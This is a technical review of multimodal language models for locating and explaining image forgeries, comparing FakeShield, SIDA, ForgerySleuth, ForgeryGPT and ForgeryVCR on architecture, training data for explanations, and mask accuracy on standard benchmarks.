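BCE = − (1/N) × Σᵢ [Mᵢ log M̂ᵢ + (1 − Mᵢ) log(1 − M̂ᵢ)]

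Dice = 1 − 2 × Σᵢ M̂ᵢMᵢ / (Σᵢ M̂ᵢ + Σᵢ Mᵢ)

N is the number of pixels, Mᵢ is 1 if pixel i is altered and 0 otherwise, and M̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that pixel i is altered. When every prediction is exactly 0 or 1, the Dice loss equals 1 minus pixel F1.

The two mask terms make up for each other's weaknesses. In the image of a million pixels with 10,000 altered, a model that gives every pixel a probability of 0.01 locates nothing. Its BCE is still only 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a model that predicts 0.5 everywhere, but the first model's Dice loss is 0.99, almost the maximum. BCE gives a steady signal at each pixel, even when the predicted and true regions do not overlap.

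LISA (Lai et al.) and most of its forensic successors train the mask with the same two losses, binary cross-entropy (BCE) and Dice. LISA weights BCE at 2.0 and Dice at 0.5.

### Why FakeShield trains its modules separately

Xu and colleagues chose not to train one model on both losses because they found that joint training made optimisation harder and that the tasks interfered with each other. They reasoned that detection and explanation depend more on understanding and organising language, while localisation depends more on accumulated visual knowledge.

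ForgeryVCR's training shows a similar conflict between verdict and location. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their model only for correct verdicts, its detection accuracy was 0.794 and its pixel IoU was 0.469. Adding a reward for accurate boxes raised the IoU to 0.501 but lowered the accuracy to 0.734. A further reward for useful calls to forensic tools raised accuracy to 0.826 and IoU to 0.531, so the conflict was avoidable within a single model.

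Lai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their jointly trained model reached a per-image IoU of 0.536 on the validation set of their benchmark, while a pipeline that passed only a language model's text answer to a separate segmentation network reached 0.382. But the parts of that pipeline had not been trained to work together. FakeShield's localisation module has access to the picture as well as the description, and learns its own segmentation token. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against loosely coupled parts than against FakeShield's kind of separation.

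FakeShield produces its text without using the mask, then uses the text to help produce the mask. A localisation module that receives "the boat on the left" can still use the picture to place the mask elsewhere. Because the modules are separate, training never penalises the detection module for a bad mask, even if its description caused the error.

### Two special tokens in one model

*SIDA* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on LISA and keeps everything in one language model. It adds a detection token beside the segmentation token. A small classifier takes the detection token's vector, h_det, and labels the image as real, fully synthetic or tampered. The system draws a mask only if the label is "tampered", so a tampered image given another label gets no mask.

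Huang and colleagues wanted the detection vector to help with the mask. A linear layer F first gives it the same size as the segmentation vector, and an attention step then combines the two:

h′_seg = Attention(query = F(h_det), key = h_seg, value = h_seg) + h_seg

Removing this step lowered the IoU on their own test images from 0.438 to 0.388, and replacing it with a plain fully connected layer gave 0.389. The formula does not explain the gain, because attention divides a total weight of 1 among the keys. If the only key is one segmentation vector, that vector always gets the full weight, and the detection vector has no influence on the result. Either the working system passes in more than one vector, or the improvement came from somewhere else.

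Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns from detection and mask losses alone:

L = λ_det × CE(D̂, D) + λ_mask × [λ_bce × BCE(M̂, M) + λ_dice × Dice(M̂, M)]

D is the true label of the image. The second phase adds a cross-entropy term for the explanation and uses LoRA to update only the language model. The first phase uses roughly 70,000 tampered images with masks, while the second uses 3,000 written descriptions, a third of them about tampered images. SIDA therefore learned where alterations are mostly without any text about them.

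SIDA's mask and explanation depend on shared features, but the mask decoder does not receive the explanation as input, and the language model does not receive the mask. The verdict comes from the classifier rather than the explanation's wording, so the design does not prevent SIDA from labeling an image "tampered" while its explanation calls the image authentic.

### Forensic traces for the mask decoder

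The vision encoder of a typical MLLM learned from captioned pictures, which is a poor preparation for noticing a broken noise pattern. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *ForgerySleuth*, therefore added a separate network, the trace encoder. It begins with constrained convolutions, trainable filters that extract a kind of noise residual. The mask decoder receives these trace features f_t, ordinary visual features f_c from SAM's encoder, and the segmentation vector. The explanation comes from the language model's hidden vectors h̃ through its usual output layer, H:

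M̂ = D(f_c, f_t, h_seg)

explanation = H(h̃)

The decoder's first attention layer relates the segmentation vector to the traces. Later layers relate the refined vector to the visual features, which helps fit the mask to the outlines in the picture. Without the trace encoder, pixel F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.637 on CASIA v1 and from 0.518 to 0.323 on NIST16.

But the formula for the explanation does not include f_t, the trace encoder's output. In one sample answer, about a man with a dog's head, ForgerySleuth lists colour, texture and sharpness under "low-level pixel statistics". The language model could base that list only on its own image input and on patterns learned from similar answers in training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the trace encoder reduces invented evidence. It may do so indirectly, since the mask loss also adjusts the language model during training, but their test without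 the trace encoder measured only the masks.

The position of the segmentation token also affects whether the explanation can influence the mask, because a language model computes the vector at each position from that position and the ones before it. In LISA's sample answers, the explanation comes after the token and so cannot have influenced the mask. ForgerySleuth's sample answer lists its clues first, then gives the verdict through a special token for "fake", and ends with the segmentation token. The clues can therefore influence both the verdict and the mask.

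Sun and colleagues finished training with a round on explanations that experts had corrected. After that round, a GPT-4 judge's score for the explanations rose from 8.71 to 9.45 out of 10, but the accuracy of the masks barely changed. Pixel F1 went from 0.705 to 0.710 on IMD2020 and from 0.571 to 0.562 on CocoGlide, a set of AI edits.

### Drawing the mask before the text

*ForgeryGPT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order. A network called the FL-Expert produces the mask without the language model, which then receives the mask as part of its input.

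The FL-Expert is built on CLIP. It keeps CLIP's original encoders frozen and learns two general prompts, one for authentic content and one for forged content. The prompts name no object, because a phrase like "a forged person" would be of little use for a forged boat. The network compares each patch of the picture with both prompts at four depths of the vision encoder. A second, trainable vision encoder supplies finer detail, and an attention step merges its features with CLIP's. The decoder combines all of this evidence:

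M̂ = Decoder(f_cross, f_enhanced, f_vocab)

Here f_cross contains the comparisons with the prompts, f_enhanced contains the merged features, and f_vocab is the final output of the trainable encoder. A mask encoder then converts M̂ into tokens, and the language model receives these tokens along with the image tokens and the question.

The published loss is a weighted sum of a cross-entropy term for the verdict and a Dice term for the mask. It has no separate term for the explanation, although the last stage of training uses 48,000 dialogues about forged pictures. The language model presumably learns from those dialogues with the usual cross-entropy loss over tokens.

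In this design the text depends on the mask, and an experiment confirms that the language model uses the mask. Removing the mask encoder lowered average detection accuracy over four test sets from 0.804 to 0.761, and removing the FL-Expert as well lowered it to 0.680. Guo, Cui and Hong (2026) also produce the mask before the text in *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization*.

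### Writing a box and letting SAM fill it

A simpler method uses no special token. The language model writes the corners of a bounding box as ordinary numbers, and SAM outlines the object it detects inside. *CoT Referring* (2025), a system for finding described objects in ordinary photographs, also has the language model answer yes or no to whether each of several sample points in the box lies on the object. SAM takes the box and the points as prompts, so there is no mask decoder to train.

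It is hard to teach a model to write accurate coordinates. *SAMTok* (2026), which represents a mask as two special tokens instead, points to a mismatch between cross-entropy on text and location in continuous space. If the correct left edge is 500, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the token for 500. For a given probability on 500, the loss is the same whether the model puts the rest on 501 or on 900, even though 501 would give a nearly perfect box.

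ForgeryVCR gets around this with reinforcement learning. After an initial round of training on example answers, the model produces several answers for each picture, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is

R = 1.0 × R_cls + 2.0 × R_loc + 0.5 × R_tool

R_cls is 1 for a correct verdict, but on a manipulated picture the answer must also include at least one box. R_loc is the IoU between predicted and true boxes, so a box that is off by one pixel now loses almost nothing. It is always 0 for authentic pictures. R_tool is 1 if the model called a forensic tool and then either reached a correct verdict on an authentic picture or achieved a box IoU above 0.5 on a manipulated one. A correct "manipulated" verdict with a tool call earns 1.6 points if the box IoU is 0.3 and 3.5 points if the box is perfect.

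SAM2 draws the final mask from the box and has no forensic training, so the mask can be less accurate than the box. On Columbia, ForgeryVCR's boxes had an IoU of 0.926 and its masks only 0.765, probably because SAM2 outlines objects and a pasted region may not follow the outline of one. On DSO-1, another splicing collection, the masks scored slightly higher than the boxes, at 0.515 compared with 0.481. Averaged over all nine test sets, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.339 and 0.338.

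Here, the language model affects the mask only through the coordinates it outputs. The standard version of ForgeryVCR produces a verdict and a box from the tools' images without describing the evidence in words. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that writes out its reasoning first, so the reasoning can influence the box.

### What the explanation can be evidence of

| System | What guides the mask | What the explanation is based on | Dependence |
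|---|---|---|---|
| FakeShield | The picture and the finished description | The picture and the domain tag | Mask on text |
| SIDA | The picture and a vector from the language model | The same language model's features | Both on shared features |
| ForgerySleuth | The picture, forensic traces and a vector computed after the clues | The picture, without the traces | Both on shared features, and mask also on text |
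| ForgeryGPT | The FL-Expert's analysis of the picture | The picture and the mask | Text on mask |
| ForgeryVCR | The picture and a written box | Tool images, in the version that writes reasons | Mask on box, and box on any written reasons |

None of these designs gives a reviewer reason to treat a mask over the boat and a paragraph about the boat as two findings that support each other. FakeShield's localisation module receives the paragraph before it draws the mask, and ForgeryGPT's language model receives the mask before it writes the paragraph. In SIDA, a single misleading feature can affect both outputs.

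What the text can reveal about the mask also depends on which is produced first. FakeShield uses its description to produce the mask, so the description can be part of the reason why the mask is where it is. One could test this by replacing "boat" with "pier" in the description, without changing the picture, and checking whether the mask moves. ForgeryGPT produces its explanation after the mask, so the explanation can't have caused it. The explanation can describe what is odd about the marked region, but the language model receives only the mask from the FL-Expert, with no other information about why that region was marked. If the FL-Expert marks an unaltered pier, the mask may lead the language model to describe the pier as suspicious.

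## Where do the models learn what to say about a forgery?

Models learn to explain forgeries from reference answers, which they are trained to reproduce with a cross-entropy loss. The standard datasets of manipulated photographs include masks but no descriptions, so researchers had to add descriptions later. Several groups used GPT-4o to write them, showing it where the image had been altered before asking what was wrong with the picture.

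### The texts behind FakeShield

Xu and colleagues trained FakeShield on the MMTD-Set, which pairs about 106,000 pictures, roughly half of them altered, with texts written by GPT-4o. For each altered picture, GPT-4o received the picture, its true mask and a long prompt. It had to describe where the altered area was, what it contained and what errors were visible. The prompt for Photoshop and AI edits lists eight things to consider: lighting, duplicated areas, edges, resolution, perspective, shadows, lettering and physical laws. The prompt for faces lists twelve, including missing reflections in the eyes, suspiciously perfect symmetry and badly fitted glasses. Xu and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o not to mention the mask and to write as if it were looking only at the picture.

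For authentic pictures, GPT-4o's prompt also included the answer, that the picture was genuine, along with a similar checklist and a request for reasons to trust the picture.

Some of the resulting texts are good. One, about a phone with an altered screen, describes jumbled, inverted characters that any reader can check. Others are less convincing. For a seaside picture with an altered lighthouse, GPT-4o listed five faults, including that the lighthouse's scale seemed slightly off, which nobody can check without knowing the building's height and distance. For a picture with altered mountains, the text describes the transition between the peaks and the sky as unnaturally smooth, but then describes the edges against the same sky as unusually crisp.

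### Knowing the answer in advance

A mask shows where a picture changed, but not what a viewer could have noticed there, so GPT-4o's locations should be mostly right, while its reasons may be guesses. The prompt encourages guessing because it requires GPT-4o to name visible errors, doesn't allow vague answers and gives no way to reply that the edit looks flawless, even though a skilful edit may have no visible error. Xu and colleagues don't describe any human check of GPT-4o's texts.

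FakeShield is then trained to reproduce these texts without the mask. Suppose the references mention inconsistent lighting for 80% of altered pictures, whether or not the lighting is wrong. The model minimizes its average loss by giving that phrase a probability of 0.8 whenever it classifies a picture as altered. It learns how often GPT-4o mentions inconsistent lighting without learning to detect it. The texts for authentic pictures make this worse, since they use the same headings and describe the lighting as natural and the edges as continuous. A model can use some other cue to decide whether a picture is altered, then fill in the headings to match.

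The training permits this, though it need not happen every time. When a reference correctly mentions jumbled lettering, training rewards the model for noticing it. But the loss treats a real observation and a plausible invention the same way.

Xu and colleagues compared the most frequent words in FakeShield's answers with those in the reference answers and found them "basically the same". They took this as a sign that FakeShield had learned to assess things like physical laws, edges and resolution, but a model that had learned only the vocabulary would give the same result.

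### What a high CSS measures

Xu and colleagues scored the explanations by their CSS with reference texts, which GPT-4o had again written with access to the mask. The table gives the scores for FakeShield, GPT-4o without the mask, and InternVL2-26B, the best of the three open models compared.

| Test set | GPT-4o without the mask | InternVL2-26B | FakeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA1+ | 0.518 | 0.676 | 0.876 |
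| IMD2020 | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.754 |
| Columbia | 0.562 | 0.616 | 0.879 |
| Coverage | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.868 |
| NIST16 | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.809 |
| DSO-1 | 0.580 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Korus | 0.555 | 0.630 | 0.794 |
| Faces | 0.564 | 0.657 | 0.845 |
| AI edits | 0.629 | 0.675 | 0.886 |

FakeShield scored about 0.75 to 0.89, well above GPT-4o's 0.52 to 0.63. Some of this gap must reflect real failures, because an untuned model often misses the edit and then describes the picture as authentic. But FakeShield was also trained on tens of thousands of texts with the same layout, headings and vocabulary as the references. GPT-4o had no such training, and without the mask it scored poorly against reference texts it had written itself. It even scored below InternVL2-26B on all nine sets, which may have as much to do with writing style as with forensic skill.

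A high CSS is also poor evidence that a model's mask is accurate. FakeShield had a higher CSS on AI edits (0.886) than on IMD2020 (0.754), but its masks were less accurate on the AI edits, with an IoU of 0.18 compared with 0.50.

Xu and colleagues do not report two controls that would help separate content from style. The first would compare FakeShield's text with the reference for a different altered picture, to show how much similarity comes from the shared format alone. The second would compare two mask-informed texts that GPT-4o wrote for the same picture, to show how high a score can realistically be.

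### Experts as editors

Sun and colleagues added human review when they made ForgeryAnalysis, the training texts for ForgerySleuth. For each of 4,000 altered photographs, they gave GPT-4o the photograph, a copy with the altered region highlighted, the type of manipulation and a worked example. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they let GPT-4o leave out some kinds of clue and give only its most confident points. Experts then discarded answers that lacked detail and deleted wrong or irrelevant clues from the rest, which left 2,370 texts. More than two experts cross-checked 618 of these for evaluation, and the other 1,752 were used for training.

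Expert review can catch invented artefacts, but it works better for some clues than for others. An expert can look at a shadow and see that nothing is wrong with it. The texts also include "low-level" clues such as noise and generator fingerprints, which a person often cannot judge by eye. GPT-4o had no noise measurement, and the paper does not describe the experts making one. A sentence about mismatched noise could therefore pass review because it sounds plausible for a spliced picture.

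The corrected texts were too few for the earlier stage of training, so Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-13B on them and had it write 50,000 more, again with the altered region highlighted. These new texts outnumber the corrected ones used in training by 28 to 1, and the paper reports no comparable review of them.

This material still made a large difference. Without it, ForgerySleuth's pixel F1 on IMD2020 fell from 0.710 to 0.094, and a GPT-4 judge's score for its explanations fell from 9.45 to 5.09 out of 10. But the 50,000 pictures came with masks as well as texts, so the experiment can't show how much the texts contributed.

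### People with the mask in front of them

People wrote the descriptions in MMTT, a collection of manipulated faces. The survey *Evolving from Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection* (2024) lists 128,303 image-text pairs in the collection. *Generating Attribution Reports for Manipulated Facial Images* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 152,217 in the current version. The faces come from two public collections of portraits, and the manipulations are face swaps, edits of features such as hair, and inpainting.

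Lian and colleagues hired 30 annotators from a professional agency. Each annotator saw the original face, the altered face and the mask, and had to describe only the flaws inside the mask, in at most 120 words and without referring to the original. They had to look at each pair for at least a minute, or more than 2,500 hours for the whole collection. Software flagged any text that mentioned a part outside the mask, and auditors cross-checked samples. In one example, quality control removed a remark about an oddly shaped ear because the ear was outside the mask.

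Lian and colleagues describe the texts as highly consistent but report no agreement figure, so it is unknown how often two annotators would name the same flaws in the same face.

These annotators had the answer, as GPT-4o did, but they also had the original to compare with. That makes it easy to describe a *difference* as if it were a *flaw*. One text describes a mohawk as having an "unnatural, asymmetrical cut with a shaved side", which could accurately describe a real haircut. Another describes a man's left eyebrow as lower than his right, as it is on many real faces. Such statements can be true and refer to the right part of the picture without giving a reader any reason to think it is fake.

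ForgeryTalker, the model that Lian and colleagues trained on MMTT, does not judge whether a face is fake, because it is designed for faces that another detector has already flagged. One network predicts which of 21 facial parts the annotator mentioned, and a language model then describes the problems in those parts. The main score for the text is CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases it shares with the reference, giving more weight to distinctive ones. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. ForgeryTalker reached a CIDEr of 59.3 and a mask IoU of 0.737, while FakeShield, fine-tuned on the same data, reached 10.0 and 0.474.

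Much of the CIDEr score depends on mentioning the same parts as the annotator. When Lian and colleagues gave the network the correct list of parts, CIDEr rose from 59.3 to 95.1. The network's own list overlapped with the annotator's by only 41%, measured like IoU but over parts instead of pixels. Some of that disagreement may be a matter of taste, since a face swap changes the whole face and the annotator has to choose which parts to describe.

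The annotators' writing style matters at least as much. Without further training, ForgeryTalker scored 113.3 on DQ_F++, another collection of described faces, but 2.2 on the faces in SynthScars. Lian and colleagues attribute the low score largely to SynthScars' annotators writing in a different style. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, supports that explanation, as it was slightly higher on SynthScars (32.2) than on MMTT (28.8).

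In another experiment, leaving the edited faces out of training cut the text score (CIDEr) from 56.9 to 16.2, but the mask score (IoU) only from 0.710 to 0.682. Lian and colleagues suggest that these faces have the most varied descriptions.

Human ratings do not depend on matching a reference. Five evaluators read reports on 100 faces and gave ForgeryTalker 4.3 out of 5 for identifying artefacts without inventing any. InstructBLIP, the general model ForgeryTalker is built on, scored 3.6 after fine-tuning on the same texts.

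### The case for machine-written references

Annotators should still work with the mask. In *Towards General Visual-Linguistic Face Forgery Detection*, a separate project from ForgerySleuth, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the face parts named in the annotations with the true masks. In one forgery that altered only the mouth, both a human annotator and GPT-4o also named the nose. Over the whole test, more than a third of the parts named by human annotators were unaltered, and GPT-4o-mini did about as badly.

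Sun, Chen and colleagues' own method compares each altered face with its original. It finds a region that changed, such as the mouth or eyes, then measures differences in colour, blur, structure and texture and checks for a blending boundary. It turns the findings into a short draft, for example that the mouth "lacks natural texture", which GPT-4o-mini expands using both images. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA on each kind of text. Precision in the table is the share of named parts that were actually altered.

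| Source of the training texts | Precision of the texts | Precision of LLaVA's explanations | LLaVA's detection accuracy, FaceForensics++ | LLaVA's detection accuracy, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 62.5% | 62.9% | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.3% | 58.3% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with measured drafts | 89.5% | 88.1% | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The guided texts have high precision partly because the method chooses its regions from the same masks that the test uses. LLaVA's own score is better evidence, since LLaVA was given only the picture. In every row, its precision was within about three points of that of the texts it was trained on, so it seems to have learned the errors in those texts along with the correct information. Better locations helped detection much less, improving it by only one point over GPT-4o-mini alone.

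This is the best argument for giving a machine the mask. The location is far more likely to be right, and a fixed prompt keeps the format more consistent than 30 people can. Using a machine also saves time. *XPlainVerse* (2026) describes a collection of a million images with explanations. At MMTT's minimum of one minute per image, a person would need nearly 17,000 hours just to look at them.

None of this shows that the stated reason is right. The precision in the table counts a text as correct if it names the mouth and the mouth was altered, even if the reason it gives is a shadow that isn't there. *XPlainVerse* criticises explanation models trained on small or synthetic datasets as "fluent but weakly tied to actual image artifacts".

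### Giving the reasons a better basis

Some newer projects put more effort into the explanations used for training. For *ForenX* (2025), which deals with fully generated images, people mark each suspicious place and say what is wrong with it, and GPT-4 Vision only combines their notes into a summary. *DocShield* (2026), which deals with forged documents, still has a model write the explanations using the mask, but adds an automatic reviewer that sends each text through further rounds until it passes a strict threshold, for example 98 out of 100. This review should catch contradictions like the smooth and crisp mountains, but it is less reliable against plausible inventions, which the reviewer may also accept.

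*EditSleuth* (2026) uses image-editing datasets, which contain the original image, the editing instruction and the result. Its reasoning texts follow fixed rules rather than a language model's impressions, and each claim about the edit traces back to a computed value that others can check. It still has the MMTT problem, because a value computed by comparing the two images may describe a change that can't be seen in the edited image alone.

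*Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) addresses this more directly by hiding the answer from the model that writes the explanation. A "student" model explores the picture without the mask and crops areas that look suspicious. A "teacher" model, which has the mask, checks how well each crop covers the altered region and guides the search. The resulting explanations are closer to what a model could find from the picture alone. But when the student fails repeatedly, the teacher gives it the true location. Explanations written using the true location are therefore most likely for the hardest forgeries, where an honest explanation might say that nothing looks wrong.

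## How accurately do fine-tuned models locate altered pixels?

Masks are easier to score than explanations because whoever made the test picture knows which pixels changed, while there is no agreed list of what a correct explanation should contain. On the standard manipulated-image datasets, FakeShield's IoU ranges from 0.14 to 0.67, and the best specialist detectors usually do better than both FakeShield and SIDA. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test pictures and on how the researchers trained the competing systems.

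### The standard test sets

Most papers on the subject test on the same few collections. The table shows what Xu and colleagues used for FakeShield.

| Test set | Manipulated | Authentic | Kind of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA1+ | 920 | 800 | Copy-move (459) and splicing (461) |
| IMD2020 | 2,010 | 414 | Splicing |
| NIST16 | 564 | 0 | Splicing (288), removal (208) and copy-move (68) |
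| Korus | 220 | 0 | Splicing |
| Columbia | 180 | 0 | Splicing |
| DSO | 100 | 0 | Splicing |
| Coverage | 100 | 0 | Copy-move |
| Faces | 1,000 | 1,000 | Features edited with FaceApp |
| AI edits | 20,000 | 20,000 | Inpainting with Stable Diffusion |

The last column is simplified. It lists Korus as splicing, but Wang and colleagues show a Korus picture in which the forger removed the text from a signboard.

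CASIA1+ is a version of CASIA v1, which comes from the same source as CASIA v2, the dataset FakeShield was trained on. *ForensicsTok* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from FakeShield's, therefore treats CASIA v1 as a test on images from the same source as the training data, and uses other datasets to test whether a model generalises.

The FakeShield team made the AI edits itself. It used SAM to outline every object in everyday photographs from COCO, a large public collection, then used Stable Diffusion to redraw the object with the third-largest area in each photograph. The team made 20,000 training pictures the same way, so this test shows how FakeShield performs on a kind of edit it was trained on.

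Other papers add three more collections. CocoGlide has 512 AI-edited images, and In-the-wild has 201 manipulated images and no authentic ones. The SIDA team's SID-Set has 300,000 images, according to Guo and colleagues, divided equally into real, fully synthetic and tampered. Only the 100,000 tampered images have an altered region to locate, but they are a thousand times as many as all the images in DSO.

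### Detection scores without authentic pictures

FakeShield's published detection accuracy is 0.98 on Columbia, 0.97 on Coverage and DSO, 0.95 on CASIA1+ and 0.83 on IMD2020. The test used no authentic pictures from Columbia, Coverage or DSO, so accuracy on those three is the share of forgeries the system flagged, and a program that called every picture manipulated would score 1.00.

FakeShield's 83% accuracy on IMD2020 is also weak evidence of detection skill. If the test used all 2,424 pictures, labelling every one as manipulated would achieve the same score. Among the photographic sets, only CASIA1+ gives good evidence of that skill, because FakeShield scored 95% there and labelling every picture as manipulated would score 53%.

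In an early version of the ForgeryVCR paper, Wang and colleagues tested FakeShield on both manipulated and authentic pictures. Accuracy was still 0.92 on Columbia, but it was 0.63 on DSO and 0.51 on Coverage. DSO and Coverage each had 100 manipulated and 100 authentic pictures, so the number of each kind of error can be calculated from the accuracy and image-level F1. FakeShield flagged 75 of the manipulated pictures and 73 of the authentic ones on Coverage, and 89 of the manipulated and 63 of the authentic ones on DSO.

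SIDA made the opposite error. It flagged one of the 100 manipulated pictures in each set and no authentic ones, for an accuracy of 0.505.

### How good are FakeShield's masks?

The mask scores in the next table do not have this problem, because they cover only manipulated pictures. The table lists FakeShield's published IoU, the IoU Guo and colleagues measured with the released model, and the best result among the seven specialist models Xu and colleagues retrained on FakeShield's data.

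| Test set | FakeShield, published | FakeShield, released version | Best of seven specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| CASIA1+ | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| IMD2020 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| DSO | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| NIST16 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AI edits | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Korus | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Faces | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

According to the published figures, FakeShield matches or beats all seven specialist models on every test set. Its lead is clear on IMD2020 and DSO but small on Columbia. However, the seven did not include TruFor, one of the strongest specialists in other comparisons.

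The released version scores below the published results on seven of the eight sets, and on three of them it falls behind the best specialist. Its mean IoU is 0.34, while the eight published scores average 0.375. Guo and colleagues give the published mean as 0.39, which makes the drop look larger than it is. The one improvement, on faces, is doubtful because Guo and colleagues report a pixel F1 of 0.24 for the same masks, and F1 can't be lower than IoU if both are averaged over the same pictures. Without faces, the mean falls from 0.41 in the published results to 0.35 in the released version.

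The difference could come from a different training run or from how each team prepared the images. Wang and colleagues also got lower scores than the published ones on some datasets in their early version, including 0.23 on NIST16 and 0.10 on Korus, so the released version's figures are probably a better guide to what a user would get.

A mean IoU of 0.54 could describe a system that gets every mask half right, or one that draws some excellent masks and misses other edits completely. The pixel F1 helps distinguish the two, because it exceeds IoU only for masks that are partly right. Suppose that a share p of the masks all have the same IoU, x, and that the rest miss completely. Then

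mean IoU = p × x

mean F1 = p × 2x / (1 + x)

On CASIA1+, FakeShield's published mean IoU is 0.54 and its mean F1 is 0.60. If it either missed an edit completely or outlined it with the same IoU every time, these means would imply that it finds about 68% of edits, with an IoU of 0.80 on each. Real masks vary more, but the figures suggest that FakeShield's errors come more from marking the wrong place than from drawing rough edges. That would fit with its use of SAM, which draws clean outlines around whatever it selects.

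### A correct verdict with the wrong region

The gap between detection and localisation is widest for AI edits. On these pictures, FakeShield's main results give a detection accuracy of 0.98, a CSS of 0.89 for the explanations, and an IoU of 0.18 for the masks. With the pixel F1 of 0.24, the calculation used for CASIA1+ gives x = 0.50 and p = 0.36. The scores are therefore consistent with a system that found about a third of the edits, outlined those only moderately well, and missed the rest. A reader would still nearly always get a correct verdict and a text close to the reference.

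Xu and colleagues report detection accuracies of 0.93 for faces and 0.98 for AI edits in their main results, but 0.98 for faces and 0.93 for AI edits in a later experiment. A separate comparison of face detectors also gives 0.98 for faces, so the two columns were probably swapped in the main results, and the accuracy for AI edits may be 0.93. With either number, the model detects manipulation far more reliably than it locates the altered pixels.

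Accuracy depends partly on the domain tag, the classifier's guess at the family of manipulation. When Xu and colleagues removed the tag generator, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.72 on AI edits and from 0.95 to 0.92 on CASIA1+. Nebioglu and colleagues found that inpainting programs can leave traces across the whole picture, so a classifier does not need to identify the redrawn object to recognise that a picture has been inpainted.

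FakeShield still detected edits far better than it located them when the inpainting program changed. Xu and colleagues made 2,000 more edits with two unseen generators, ControlNet inpainting and SDXL inpainting. FakeShield's accuracy was 0.99 on both, but its IoU was only 0.18 on both. The same gap appeared in CAT-Net, a specialist model that looks for compression traces and contains no language model. Its accuracy was 0.90 and 0.86, while its IoU was only 0.11 and 0.06.

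Guo and colleagues report that SIDA located AI edits more accurately than FakeShield, with an IoU of 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the model's size, compared with 0.18 for FakeShield on the same set. It is unclear how SIDA was trained for this test. They write in the text that they retrained it on FakeShield's data, but in the results caption they describe it as the officially released model. The released model would already have learned from tens of thousands of AI edits in SID-Set.

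*From Detection to Localization* reports the opposite pattern for FakeShield on So-Fake, another collection. FakeShield's detection accuracy was only 0.67, but its IoU was 0.34, nearly twice as high as on its own AI edits. The paper scores the masks of all tampered images, including those that a system failed to flag, so the two results are measured separately. Detection accuracy appears to be a poor guide to mask quality.

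### How much does the description help the mask?

FakeShield's localisation module takes the finished description as input. Xu and colleagues retrained the module with different inputs and measured the IoU again.

| Input to the localisation module | CASIA1+ | IMD2020 | Faces | AI edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and image tokens | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Question and image tokens | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
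| Question and domain tag | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The description helps, most of all on AI edits. In the last row, the module's language model receives no image tokens, only the question and a tag naming one of three families. Surprisingly, the system still reaches an IoU of 0.49 on CASIA1+, about nine tenths of the full system's score. The question and tag contain no information about where the altered pixels are, but SAM still receives the picture through its own encoder, and fine-tuning has adapted it to forgeries.

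FakeShield's ability to locate edits seems to come mostly from the fine-tuned SAM. This limits how much a wrong description can distort the mask, and makes an accurate mask weak evidence that the language model understood the edit.

### Specialists and language models with the same training

Xu and colleagues compared FakeShield with specialists of their own choosing. Wang and colleagues later retrained the selected systems on the same data for a comparison in the 2026 version of the ForgeryVCR paper. ForgeryVCR, which lets a language model call forensic tools, came first with a mean IoU of 0.338 over nine test sets. Among the others, SIDA and the specialist CoDE each scored 0.293, and FakeShield scored 0.255. CoDE treats marking the pixels as a series of decisions, which it learns to make by reinforcement learning. Three of ForgeryVCR's authors also developed CoDE, so they may have known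 better than most how to train it.

CoDE and SIDA tie largely because of SID-Set. Wang and colleagues weight each test set by its number of manipulated pictures, and SID-Set has about 78% of them, while the other eight sets have fewer than 2,800 combined. The team notes that a set this large dominates the mean. Without SID-Set, the means are about 0.47 for CoDE, 0.38 for FakeShield, 0.36 for TruFor and 0.30 for SIDA, which puts FakeShield well ahead of SIDA instead of behind it.

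Both means are valid, but the mean over nine sets mostly measures performance on SID-Set's AI edits, while the mean without SID-Set mostly measures performance on conventional photo editing, which is also what ForgeryVCR's training data contained. The scores imply an IoU on SID-Set of about 0.29 for SIDA, 0.24 for CoDE and 0.22 for FakeShield.

The next table gives the results from the early version of the paper, which left out SID-Set. They show how much the ranking changes from one dataset to another.

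| Test set | TruFor | CoDE | FakeShield | SIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | 0.623 | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.251 |
| Columbia | 0.688 | 0.853 | 0.658 | 0.394 |
| DSO | 0.867 | 0.266 | 0.416 | 0.131 |
| In-the-wild | 0.536 | 0.450 | 0.427 | 0.341 |
| Coverage | 0.451 | 0.359 | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| NIST16 | 0.317 | 0.340 | 0.229 | 0.264 |
| Korus | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| CocoGlide | 0.294 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.382 |
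| Mean, weighted by pictures | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Mean, each set equal | 0.510 | 0.438 | 0.376 | 0.266 |

TruFor or CoDE scores highest of the four on every set except CocoGlide, the only one made up of AI edits, where FakeShield leads. FakeShield does badly on Coverage, where every edit is a copy-move, as one would expect if its masks depend on finding an object that looks out of place. However, specialists as a class do not outperform FakeShield, since the other five in the comparison had weighted means between 0.25 and 0.36, below FakeShield's 0.405.

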